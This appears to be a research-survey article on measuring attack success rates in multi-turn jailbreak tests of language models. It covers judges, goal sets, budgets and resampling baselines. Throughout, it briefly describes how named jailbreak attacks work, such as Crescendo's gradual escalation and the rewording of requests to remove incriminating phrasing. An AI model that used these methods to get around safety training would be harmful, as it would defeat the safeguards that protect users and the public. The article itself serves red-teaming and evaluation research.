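# Attack success rate in multi-turn jailbreak testing: how results depend on the attacker and the target model

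## How a multi-turn jailbreak test works

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets a language model to fulfil. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an input crafted to get around those safeguards. A single-turn jailbreak uses one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak takes place over a conversation. The early messages may look harmless, and the attacker makes the real request explicit only after the model has gone along with part of the framing.

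Researchers use attack success rate (ASR) to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger than another. But ASR depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated attacks against 21 models. Under the Crescendo attack, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fulfilled 31% of the harmful requests and OpenAI's GPT-5 fulfilled 25%. Under another attack, X-Teaming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fulfilled 3% and GPT-5 fulfilled 33%. GPT-5 therefore looks more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.5 if only Crescendo is used, but much less robust if only X-Teaming is used.

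### Goal, target, attacker model and judge

A goal is one harmful request from a test set, which the attacker tries to have fulfilled. The target is the model or deployed system under attack. Identifying the target requires both its name and the tester's settings, because the settings also affect its behaviour. These settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the temperature (how much randomness goes into each reply) and the maximum reply length (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

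The target model's system prompt and temperature vary considerably between papers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gave every target the system prompt of Llama 2, an older Meta model, so that all would share a baseline notion of safety. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added no system prompt and set the temperature to 1, while *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) set it to 0. An attacker may gain a lot by repeating a message at temperature 1, but gains little at temperature 0 because the target gives nearly the same reply each time.

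The attacker model is the language model that writes the attacking messages. Models with safety training tend to refuse to write them, so Franco used uncensored models, and Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from theirs before testing.

The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. It may be a person, a trained classifier or a language model with a scoring rubric. Many tests use both an in-loop judge, which scores replies during the attack so that the attacker can adjust, and a final judge, which decides which attacks count towards the success rate. Franco used separate judges for these jobs. A fast scorer guided the attack, then a panel of five models from five vendors re-examined each apparent success and confirmed it only if at least four agreed. Rahman and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both jobs. Judges also make mistakes, and their error rate varies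 between targets.

### Where the goals come from

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of goals that studies of multi-turn attacks often reuse. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful behaviours by hand, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation. Of these, 200 are self-contained text requests, which HarmBench calls "standard". Another 100 ask for copyrighted material, 100 come with a supporting text and 110 come with an image.

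Studies that test on HarmBench do not all use the same goals. Feng and colleagues used the 159 standard requests in the test portion, as did Zhang and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues used the first 50 behaviours. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), who introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, drew 100 at random. The number of goals also limits how small a difference the test can detect. One more success raises the rate by 0.6 percentage points with 159 goals and by 2 points with 50.

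### The loop

An automated test of a single goal runs as a loop. At turn t, the attacker model writes a message, q_t. The target sees the whole conversation so far, which Zhang and colleagues call the history, H, and replies with r_t. H_{t−1} contains every message and reply before turn t, and H_t adds q_t and r_t. A judge then compares the reply with the goal, x, and returns a score, e_t. Finally, a controller uses the history and the score to choose an action, a_t. It can advance to the next turn, retry the current turn with a new message, restart the conversation, or stop.

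```
q_t ~ G(π, x, H_{t−1}, e_{<t})     the attacker model writes a message
r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})             the target replies
e_t = E(r_t, x)                    the judge scores the reply
a_t = C(H_t, e_t)                  the controller picks the next action
```

M is the target model, π is the plan for the conversation, and e_{<t} stands for the scores from earlier turns. The tilde in the first line means that the attacker model samples its message, so a second run with the same settings will usually produce a different conversation.

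Most of what distinguishes multi-turn testing comes from the second line, where r_t depends on H_{t−1}. The target can refuse a message at turn 1 and fully answer the same message at turn 5. If the attacker writes each message in response to the last reply, different targets also receive different messages under the same procedure, so there is no fixed list of prompts to run against every model. Russinovich and colleagues said this makes a conventional multi-turn test set hard to build, and proposed running the automated attack itself as the benchmark.

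Zhang and colleagues divide the attacking side into five parts:

- The judge, E, supplies the scores.
- The conversation plan, π, sets the general course before any message goes out, for instance a persona or an order of topics.
- Message generation, G, turns the plan into wording. Some attacks write all their messages before the conversation starts, and others write each one after reading the last reply.
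- Refinement, U, rewords a message that failed, without moving on to the next step of the plan.
- Flow control, C, decides how to spend the remaining budget: on another try at this turn, on the next turn, or on a fresh conversation.

Attacks with the same name can differ in any of the five. For Crescendo, for example, Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each reply and then check the verdict, whereas the version in *MT-JailBench* uses a five-point judge adapted from two other attacks.

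Retries also make conversations look shorter than they were. When the target refuses, the tool that Russinovich and colleagues built deletes the refused question from the target's history and tries another, up to ten times. The refusal stays only in the attacker model's record. A conversation with five recorded turns may therefore have taken eight or ten target calls, which include every response the target generates, even those later deleted. Studies differ in whether they count turns or target calls. Feng and colleagues count only the turns left in the final conversation when they report how many each attack needs. Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on turns and total exchanges.

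### The attacks

Five multi-turn attacks come up often. Crescendo opens with an innocuous question about the topic and escalates in small steps, each building on the target's last reply. Chain of Attack prepares several sequences of messages and checks after every reply whether the conversation is getting closer in meaning to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door relies on the tendency to grant a larger request after granting a small one, so it works up to the goal through a series of intermediate requests. ActorBreaker asks a model to name "actors" related to the goal, builds a conversation around one of them, and switches to another if that fails. X-Teaming splits the work among a planner that drafts varied plans, an attacker that conducts the conversation, a verifier that scores each reply from 1 to 5, and an optimizer that rewrites messages when the score drops.

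In the versions that Zhang and colleagues built, the five differ on nearly every part at once:

| Attack | Judge | Plan | Messages written | Controller reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | five-point | fixed | during the conversation | refusals |
| Chain of Attack | yes/no | fixed | in advance | similarity to the goal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | yes/no | fixed | in advance | refusals |
| ActorBreaker | five-point | new for each goal | in advance | refusals |
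| X-Teaming | five-point | new for each goal | during the conversation | the judge's score |

Multi-turn tests often include single-prompt attacks as a baseline. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, then uses the target's reply and the judge's score to write a better one. The target never sees the earlier attempts, as *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) states when describing the baselines, so PAIR can call the target many times while each conversation lasts only one turn. TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), writes several variants of each prompt and discards the weak ones. With one variant per step and none discarded, it is the same as PAIR. Best-of-N changes the prompt randomly on each try and counts a success if any version works.

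Persuasive rewriting, or PAP, rephrases the request with a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. Panfilov and colleagues class it as single-turn, and Franco ran it as one reframing with no feedback from the target. But *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of the field, lists it under multi-turn attacks, so an attack's label does not reliably show what the target received.

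### One test, three rates

A hypothetical test has 100 goals. Each conversation can last up to 5 turns, and the controller can restart after a failed conversation up to 3 times per goal, so each goal gets at most 4 conversations and 20 target calls. To keep the arithmetic simple, no turn is retried, every success comes at turn 3, and the controller stops working on a goal after its first success.

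| | Conversations | Successes | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 100 | 20 | 460 |
| First restart | 80 | 10 | 380 |
| Second restart | 70 | 6 | 338 |
| Third restart | 64 | 4 | 312 |
| Total | 314 | 40 | 1,490 |

The attacker reached 40 of 100 goals in this run. Its success rate can correctly be reported as 40% of goals, 12.7% of conversations (40 of 314), or 2.7% of responses (40 of 1,490).

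The three rates do not always put models in the same order. Suppose a second target gives way on 36 goals in the first conversation, on one more after the first restart, on one more after the second, and on none after the third. Its per-goal rate is 38%, which makes it look slightly safer than the first target, but its per-conversation rate is 38 of 289, or 13.1%, which makes it look slightly less safe. This happens because work on a goal stops at the first success, so a target that gives way early adds fewer failed conversations to the denominator.

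In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues ran each attack ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks and reported both the share of runs that succeeded and the share of tasks with at least one success. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 56.2% of runs and on 98% of tasks. Another attack, PAIR, succeeded in 40% of runs against GPT-4 and 33% against Google's Gemini Pro, but on 76% of tasks against GPT-4 and 80% against Gemini Pro. The four-point difference by task amounts to two tasks, which is too few to show that Gemini Pro was the weaker model. Still, the seven-point gap by run disappeared when the same conversations were counted by task.

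ASR alone means the rate per goal, which is the share of goals for which the judge accepts at least one counted response. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. Some studies do report a share of attacks. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks per conversation, 4 of 15, or 26.7%. Franco divides by attempts. A family of six fixed disguises, each applied to 7,826 requests, produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. If all 80 came from different requests, the rate per goal would be 1.0%, about six times as high.

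Rates per response have another defect, which is that they depend on the turn limit. In *PsychoPass* (2026), the pool of Crescendo conversations had a limit of 8 turns. Every failed conversation used all 8, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Since 69.6% of conversations succeeded, roughly one response in seven was successful. If the limit were doubled to 16 turns and the extra turns brought no new successes, the rate per response would drop to about one in ten. The target would then appear safer only because the failed conversations were longer.

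Tests also differ in which responses count. For their main figures, Feng and colleagues judge only the last reply of a conversation, but they also report a separate rate that accepts a success at any of the first ten turns. A seven-message script that gets a harmful answer at turn 4 and a refusal at turn 7 fails by the first rule and succeeds by the second. Rahman and colleagues count any reply that earns the top score as a success. Panfilov and colleagues score every reply after the run has ended and count a goal as reached if any of up to 25 replies succeeded.

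The number in labels such as ASR@1 counts different things in different papers. In *Not All Turns Matter*, the "1" means one conversation, which may contain five calls to the target model. The "25" in the ASR@25 of Panfilov and colleagues refers to individual steps of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these variants have no widely adopted names and that papers often leave the definition ambiguous.

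Suppose one paper reports an ASR of 40% for one model and another paper reports 25% for a different model, both using Crescendo on HarmBench. The 15-point difference can be attributed to the models only if the two tests also held fixed the other conditions that affect ASR.

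## Deciding what the success rate should estimate

Before fixing those conditions, a tester has to decide what the rate should measure. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which is roughly the success rate the tester would find with unlimited goals, unlimited runs and a perfect judge. Comparing two ASRs is meant to compare their estimands. If these are different kinds of quantity, more goals or a better judge will not make the comparison meaningful.

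They explain this with a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on standard care. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial. Claiming that the new treatment is superior extends the result to future patients, which requires at least a significance test. It also assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of superiority, though that measure leaves out side effects and cost. If the researchers had instead counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for standard care, the comparison would be unfair at any sample size.

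In a jailbreak test, the threat model fixes the estimand. It has three parts:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. The judge only approximates it.
- The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the result should apply to. The test set stands in for it.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what it may spend and which constraints it works under.

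The tester also needs a rule for turning judged responses into a result for each goal, such as accepting one success among many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing; two-year survival and three-year survival, for example, are not. Measurement validity means that each measured rate accurately estimates its own estimand, so the goals must really be harmful and the judge must apply the criterion correctly. Precision alone is not enough, because a tester could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

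Using the same procedure for two measurements does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in both versions. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. For example, a study of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different methods for English and French. In multi-turn tests, an adaptive attacker sends each target different messages, but the comparison can still be valid if both targets face the same attacker with the same knowledge and budget.

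### One response against the best of 392

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, such as temperature, which control how the target picks its words. Huang and colleagues compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a machine-optimised string to the request. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat and GCG scored 0.31, so they concluded that their method was more effective.

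GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while Generation Exploitation's 0.89 estimates, in effect, how often at least one of 392 does. For each goal, GCG optimised its string for 500 steps, and the target then generated one response. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one.

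The size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each response to a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1−p, and all K responses fail with probability (1−p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

```
P(at least one success in K responses) = 1 − (1 − p)^K
```

If each of K = 392 responses independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that every response fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%.

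| Success probability per response (p) | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

If p were the same for every goal, an attack with a p of 0.56%, or about one success in 180 responses, could score 0.89 on the best of 392. The formula will not predict the result of a real multi-turn test, because p differs widely between goals and an attacker that learns from each refusal does not make independent attempts. But it shows how much of a high score can come from the number of tries.

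A fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the 500 strings it produced while running. Without such a test, the published scores do not show which attack is better.

### Resampling as a baseline

To test whether the decoding settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR (the rate when each request gets a single response) stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the output more random. For this model, most of the apparent effect came from taking the best of many responses, rather than from some settings making the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed.

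The two rates can diverge because randomness spreads the successes over more goals. If two out of ten goals always succeed and the other eight never do, the one-shot ASR and the best-of-49 rate are both 0.2. If each of the ten goals instead succeeds 20% of the time, the one-shot ASR is still 0.2, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 1. The experiment showed a milder shift in the same direction. At higher temperatures, many goals became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

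If repetition alone can raise the rate this much, a complicated attack's score may also come from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this using *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 17 attacks. Attacks that revised their prompts could do so up to 50 times per question, but the no-attack baseline sent each question only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 questions unchanged, 50 times each at temperature 2.0, the rate was 0.83. Only one of the 17 attacks had scored higher on this model, at 0.88, and most had scored below 0.6.

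The 0.83 is probably too high as a measure of harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that they used the classifier Huang and colleagues had released, which was not the judge used in the original study. Later work gives reason to doubt that classifier. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8. The success rate was 80% according to the same classifier, 50% according to a language-model judge with a stricter rubric, and about 42% according to an informal manual review. Temperature also affects the success rate. In Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, the success of plain resampling on Llama 3.1 8B peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the output became incoherent.

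Even so, repetition raises the success rate under stricter judging too. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 only once, none succeeded under any of their three automated judges. A study that compared this 0% with the success rate of an attack given 100 tries would credit the attack with successes that repetition alone could have produced.

The strength of the baseline depends on the target, so testers have to measure it each time. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues reached 46% of goals by resampling 50 times and 65% by resampling 1,000 times, while an optimised attack reached 84% with 50 responses. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) compared 500 randomly altered prompts per goal with 500 repetitions of the unaltered request. On GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, the success rate with alterations was 3.5 to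 22 times as high as with repetition alone.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting one baseline with a single attempt and another with the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) had already done part of this by giving its no-attack baseline 25 tries per question. For a multi-turn attack that may use 20 target calls per goal, the matched baseline sends the bare request in 20 fresh conversations and applies the same final judge. Suppose that a single request succeeds on 5% of goals, 20 repetitions on 30% and the attack on 45%. Repetition alone then accounts for 25 points of the attack's 40-point gain over a single request, and the attack's conversations account for the other 15.

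The repetitions also have to differ from each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a target at temperature 0, so its 100 responses amounted to one attempt. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They suggest checking for this error by dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of tries. A low ratio suggests the error, but a filter that always returns the same refusal also produces one.

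### Whether the goals are harmful

A test that gives both sides equal budgets can still be invalid if some of its "harmful" requests are harmless. In Chu and colleagues' study, two annotators judged that each of the 160 questions violated the usage policies of major providers. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the questions and disagreed that all of them did. One question asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work.

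They examined the ten questions on political activities using the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One question clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 answered one of these by asking for more information. That is not a violation in a single-turn test, but as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the model might break the policy once the user replies. Whether a request is a suitable goal can therefore depend on how many turns the test allows.

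The results of Chu and colleagues show the same problem. Averaged over eight models, plain questions about political activities succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 67% for the average attack. For adult content the figures were 83% and 61%, and for undisclosed use of AI they were 94% and 64%. A likely explanation is that the plain questions were harmless and the attacks made them look suspicious or hard to understand. For terrorist content, by contrast, the average attack raised the rate from 8% to 34%.

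Harmless goals also make the difference between models look smaller. Suppose that 30 of 100 goals are harmless and both models answer all of them. Of the other 70, one model answers 7 and the other answers 28. The reported rates are 37% and 58%, a ratio of about 1.6, even though the second model gave four times as many harmful answers.

Differences in question difficulty raise a similar problem when a tester compares categories of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues note that test sets rarely calibrate difficulty, so one category may contain the equivalent of beginners' questions and another the equivalent of graduate-level ones. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may reflect only the choice of questions.

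Even a list of truly harmful requests may not represent what attackers ask. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined HarmBench and AdvBench, an older list of 520 requests. More than 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate in the list. Duplicates make a test look more precise than it is, because a model that refuses one will usually refuse the other. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, but both lists rely on openly incriminating wording that real attackers would probably avoid. When Golchin and Wetter removed this wording from the HarmBench requests, the average success rate across ten models rose from 11% to 79%. They also moved some requests into invented settings, which may have made those requests less harmful. Still, a low ASR on the original requests may be partly due to the model recognising certain phrases.

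How much this matters depends on how far the tester wants to generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to ASR. Testers who report ASR only for the 159 standard HarmBench test requests only have to allow for chance variation between runs. If they want to generalise to all harmful requests, they also have to allow for the choice of those 159 and need a reason to think that they are representative.

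### What the tester wants to claim

Showing that one attack is better than another requires testing both with the same targets, goals, final judge and budget, and including the resampling baseline. Zhang and colleagues fix the budget in *MT-JailBench* to separate the strength of an attack from the amount of search. Changing the budget can reverse the ranking. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, while DeepInception, which uses a fixed fictional template, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception had one. When both could draw up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% of goals and the rewriting attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

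What the success rate estimates also depends on whether developers tuned the attack on the goals used to test it. An attack developed and tested on HarmBench may do worse on new requests. Its score supports a claim about HarmBench requests, but a claim about the attack in general requires testing it on goals its developers did not use.

To show that one target is safer than another, the tester holds the attacking side fixed and changes the target. Each target should run with the system prompt, filters and other settings that the claim is about, and the judge has to be equally accurate on both targets. The claim should also state the attacker's budget, because the result can depend on it. When Beyer and colleagues attacked two small models with GCG, Gemma 3 1B was safer than Llama 3.1 8B against an attacker who got one response per goal, but probably no safer against one who got 50. With one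 response, the success rate was 20% for Gemma and 37% for Llama. With 50, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

Such a claim applies only to the kind of attacker tested, as the reversal between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Crescendo and X-Teaming showed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even the best version of an attack missed goals that other versions reached, so a developer who looks only at the top score may leave those weaknesses unfixed.

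A developer who says that a mitigation worked is comparing the same target with and without it. The share of attacking responses that the mitigation stops can be misleading when attackers can try again. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, one defence for Gemma 2 9B stopped 99.8% of individual responses and another stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries per goal, the first had failed on 12 of 100 goals and the second on 10. A difference of two goals is too small to show that the second was better, but the first defence's large advantage per response had disappeared.

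A mitigation can also make the model refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the claim also needs a measure of how often the model refuses such requests. And if the developer trained the mitigation on the test goals, the later rate no longer measures what the earlier one did. Because so many changes of this kind can affect comparisons over time, *Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier workshop version of the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues, advised against them in general, along with comparisons between systems and settings. The 2025 paper allows these comparisons if they meet the two requirements.

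Showing that a failure exists requires much less. One response that a competent reader confirms as harmful is enough, if the target's settings and the conversation that produced it are recorded. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming, the wider practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often serves as this kind of "existence proof". It can reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, and it doesn't require a rate, baseline or representative set of goals. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the Generation Exploitation study used 392 responses per goal. If the judge correctly labeled even one of them harmful, Llama 2 13B Chat could produce a harmful answer without any change to the request.

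## Setting the search budget

Testers who base a claim on an attack success rate, and not just on one confirmed failure, need to state a limit on how much the attacker may search. They can set the limit in several units, and the choice of unit can favour one attack or target over another.

### What a tester can limit

| Limit | Reason to use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | Reflects how long a real conversation might last | Retries and new conversations |
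| Retries per turn | Controls how often the attacker can recover from a refusal | How many conversations the attacker starts |
| Restarts per goal | Controls how many different approaches the attacker can try | The length of each conversation |
| Target calls | Every attack on a deployed model makes them, and a tester can count them | The length of each call and all work on the attacker's side |
| Attacker calls | Show how much work goes into writing the messages | The size of the attacker model |
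| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Allow for long conversations | The size and price of the models |
| Computation | Puts very different attacks on one scale | Rate limits and the risk of detection |
| Money | Matches how a real attacker would plan | Prices change, so old results go out of date |

Limits on turns, retries and restarts multiply. In the hypothetical test with 5 turns and 3 restarts, each goal could use up to 20 target calls (4 conversations × 5 turns) because the attacker never retried a turn. With 3 retries per turn, the maximum would be 80 calls (4 conversations × 5 turns × 4 messages). If a paper reports only "up to 5 turns", readers can't tell whether the maximum was 5, 20 or 80 calls per goal.

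### Fifty interactions or ten

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much these limits matter. They ran Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming on the 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for all five attacks.

Each attack ran in two settings. The original setting followed the paper that introduced the attack and allowed up to 50 interactions per goal. An interaction is one exchange with the target, plus the judge's verdict and the controller's decision about the next step. The limited setting allowed 10 interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations could last up to five turns in both settings.

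| ASR (%), original → limited | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 |

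In the limited setting, success rates fell most for attacks that start again after a failure. ActorBreaker could try five actors in the original setting, each in a new conversation, but only one in the limited setting. Its success rate fell by more than half on all four targets. X-Teaming went from ten strategies to one. Chain of Attack doesn't switch to a new plan, but it keeps returning to earlier turns until it succeeds or runs out of interactions, so it can use as many as the tester allows.

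Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door never restart in either setting. For Crescendo, the smaller budget cut only interactions and retries, and its success rates barely changed. Its rate on GPT-4o rose by 5 points, or 8 goals. A smaller budget is unlikely to have helped, so the rise is probably chance variation between runs. This suggests that the smaller drops for Foot-in-the-Door could be chance too.

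The budget also affects how much safer one target looks than another. Under Chain of Attack, the attack success rate was 11 points lower on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o with 50 interactions, and 35 points lower with 10. A test limited to 10 interactions would therefore show a large advantage for GPT-5, even though the attack usually works on both models with 50.

These rates do not show which attack is strongest, because each attack was scored by its own judge and some judges are much more lenient than others. To compare the attacks, Zhang and colleagues counted only the successes that three different judges all accepted. By that count, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four targets with 50 interactions, by 7 to 19 points. With 10 interactions, X-Teaming led only on GPT-5, and Crescendo led on the other three targets by 4 to 8 points. Any one of Crescendo's leads could be chance, since they are about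 as large as its unexplained rise on GPT-4o. But on every target, X-Teaming did worse relative to Crescendo with 10 interactions than with 50, by at least 12 points.

The experiment can't show which limit lowered the attack success rate, because interactions, retries and restarts all decreased together. X-Teaming comes closest to separating their effects, because it had three retries per turn in both settings. Its lower success rate must come from having fewer interactions and no restarts.

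Ten interactions can also take more than ten target calls. After each turn, Chain of Attack checks whether the earlier turns are helping by comparing the target's reply with one the target gives without seeing the conversation. The second reply requires an extra call, so ten interactions could take up to 20 calls. Foot-in-the-Door also tries its opening question on the target before the conversation starts.

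On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal between DeepInception and the rewriting attack, but this result has a similar weakness. They say their experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer responses from that of fewer searches.

A rough calculation suggests that losing the separate searches could explain much of the fall. With one search, rewriting succeeded on 16% of goals. Five independent searches with that chance would succeed on 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, which is close to the 64% it scored with five searches. A third run with five searches of one rewording each would help separate the effects. It would keep the number of searches while holding responses at five.

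The original limit of 25 responses per goal also understates how much the rewriting attack used its target, Vicuna. The limit does not count the calls in which Vicuna wrote the rewordings and checked its own answers for refusals.

### Equal numbers of target calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave every attack the same number of target calls per goal, B, and recorded which call first succeeded. For n goals, the success rate at that budget is

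```
s_i(B) = 1 if any of the first B responses to goal i succeeds, otherwise 0
ASR@B  = [s_1(B) + s_2(B) + ... + s_n(B)] / n
```

Plotting ASR@B for every B from 1 to the maximum gives an ASR-budget curve. The curve can never fall, because a goal the attacker reaches within one budget also counts as reached at every larger budget.

The search budget covers every response that the target generates, including refusals, warm-up calls and each response in a batch. It also covers calls that a filter blocks, which can be a large share on some targets. In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a filter blocked 40% of the calls. Leaving out blocked calls would give the attacker uncounted tries and hide part of the protection that the filter provides.

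One study compared 11 attacks, none of which used the target's weights or other internal information. The main tests used five targets and up to 100 target calls, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier as the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 standard HarmBench goals within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. TAP's early lead probably comes from using feedback to pick promising prompts, while Best-of-N keeps gaining from random changes.

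The lead at 5 calls is 34 goals and the lead at 100 is only 9, so the early advantage is much better established. The reversal also depends on the target, since TAP was still far ahead on GPT-4o at 100 calls (85.0% against 54.5%).

A second list of 100 harmful requests, JailbreakBench, gave a similar picture. These are the average success rates over the same five targets:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
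|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which has an attacker model reword the request and then places it inside a prepared scenario, led at every budget. PAIR ranked last of the eight attacks at 1 call, third at 5 and sixth at 100. It was slightly ahead of Best-of-N at 5 calls but 24 points behind at 100, so the order of the two in a paper that tested only one of these budgets would depend on which it used.

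He and colleagues redrew the set of goals 2,000 times to check how much the curves depend on the choice of goals. The overall shapes were stable, but the ranges for some attacks overlapped at particular budgets, so they advise against ranking attacks on small differences. The check reused the same responses, so it does not measure how much results would vary in a fresh run.

A search budget that is too large or too small can also hide differences between targets that would show at other budgets. With 100 calls on HarmBench, ReNeLLM's success rate was between 97.0% and 99.5% on all five targets, so the results hardly distinguished them. In a separate test on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Best-of-N succeeded on no goals with one call.

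Attacks that make the same number of target calls can differ in how many attacker calls they make. To reach 60% of the JailbreakBench goals on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of 1 target call per goal but averaged 17.5 attacker calls per goal, while PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 attacker calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed a limit of 4 target calls and averaged 30.3 attacker calls. Rainbow Teaming, which builds up a varied archive of attacking prompts, needed a limit of 82 target calls and averaged 20.0 attacker calls. No attack that relied on an attacker model had the lowest counts of both target calls and attacker calls at every success level.

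ReNeLLM's total number of model calls is even higher. A separate safety model checks whether each rewritten request still reads as harmful. If it doesn't, ReNeLLM rewrites the request again, up to ten times. He et al. count the rewrites as attacker calls but leave out the checks.

### Counting computation

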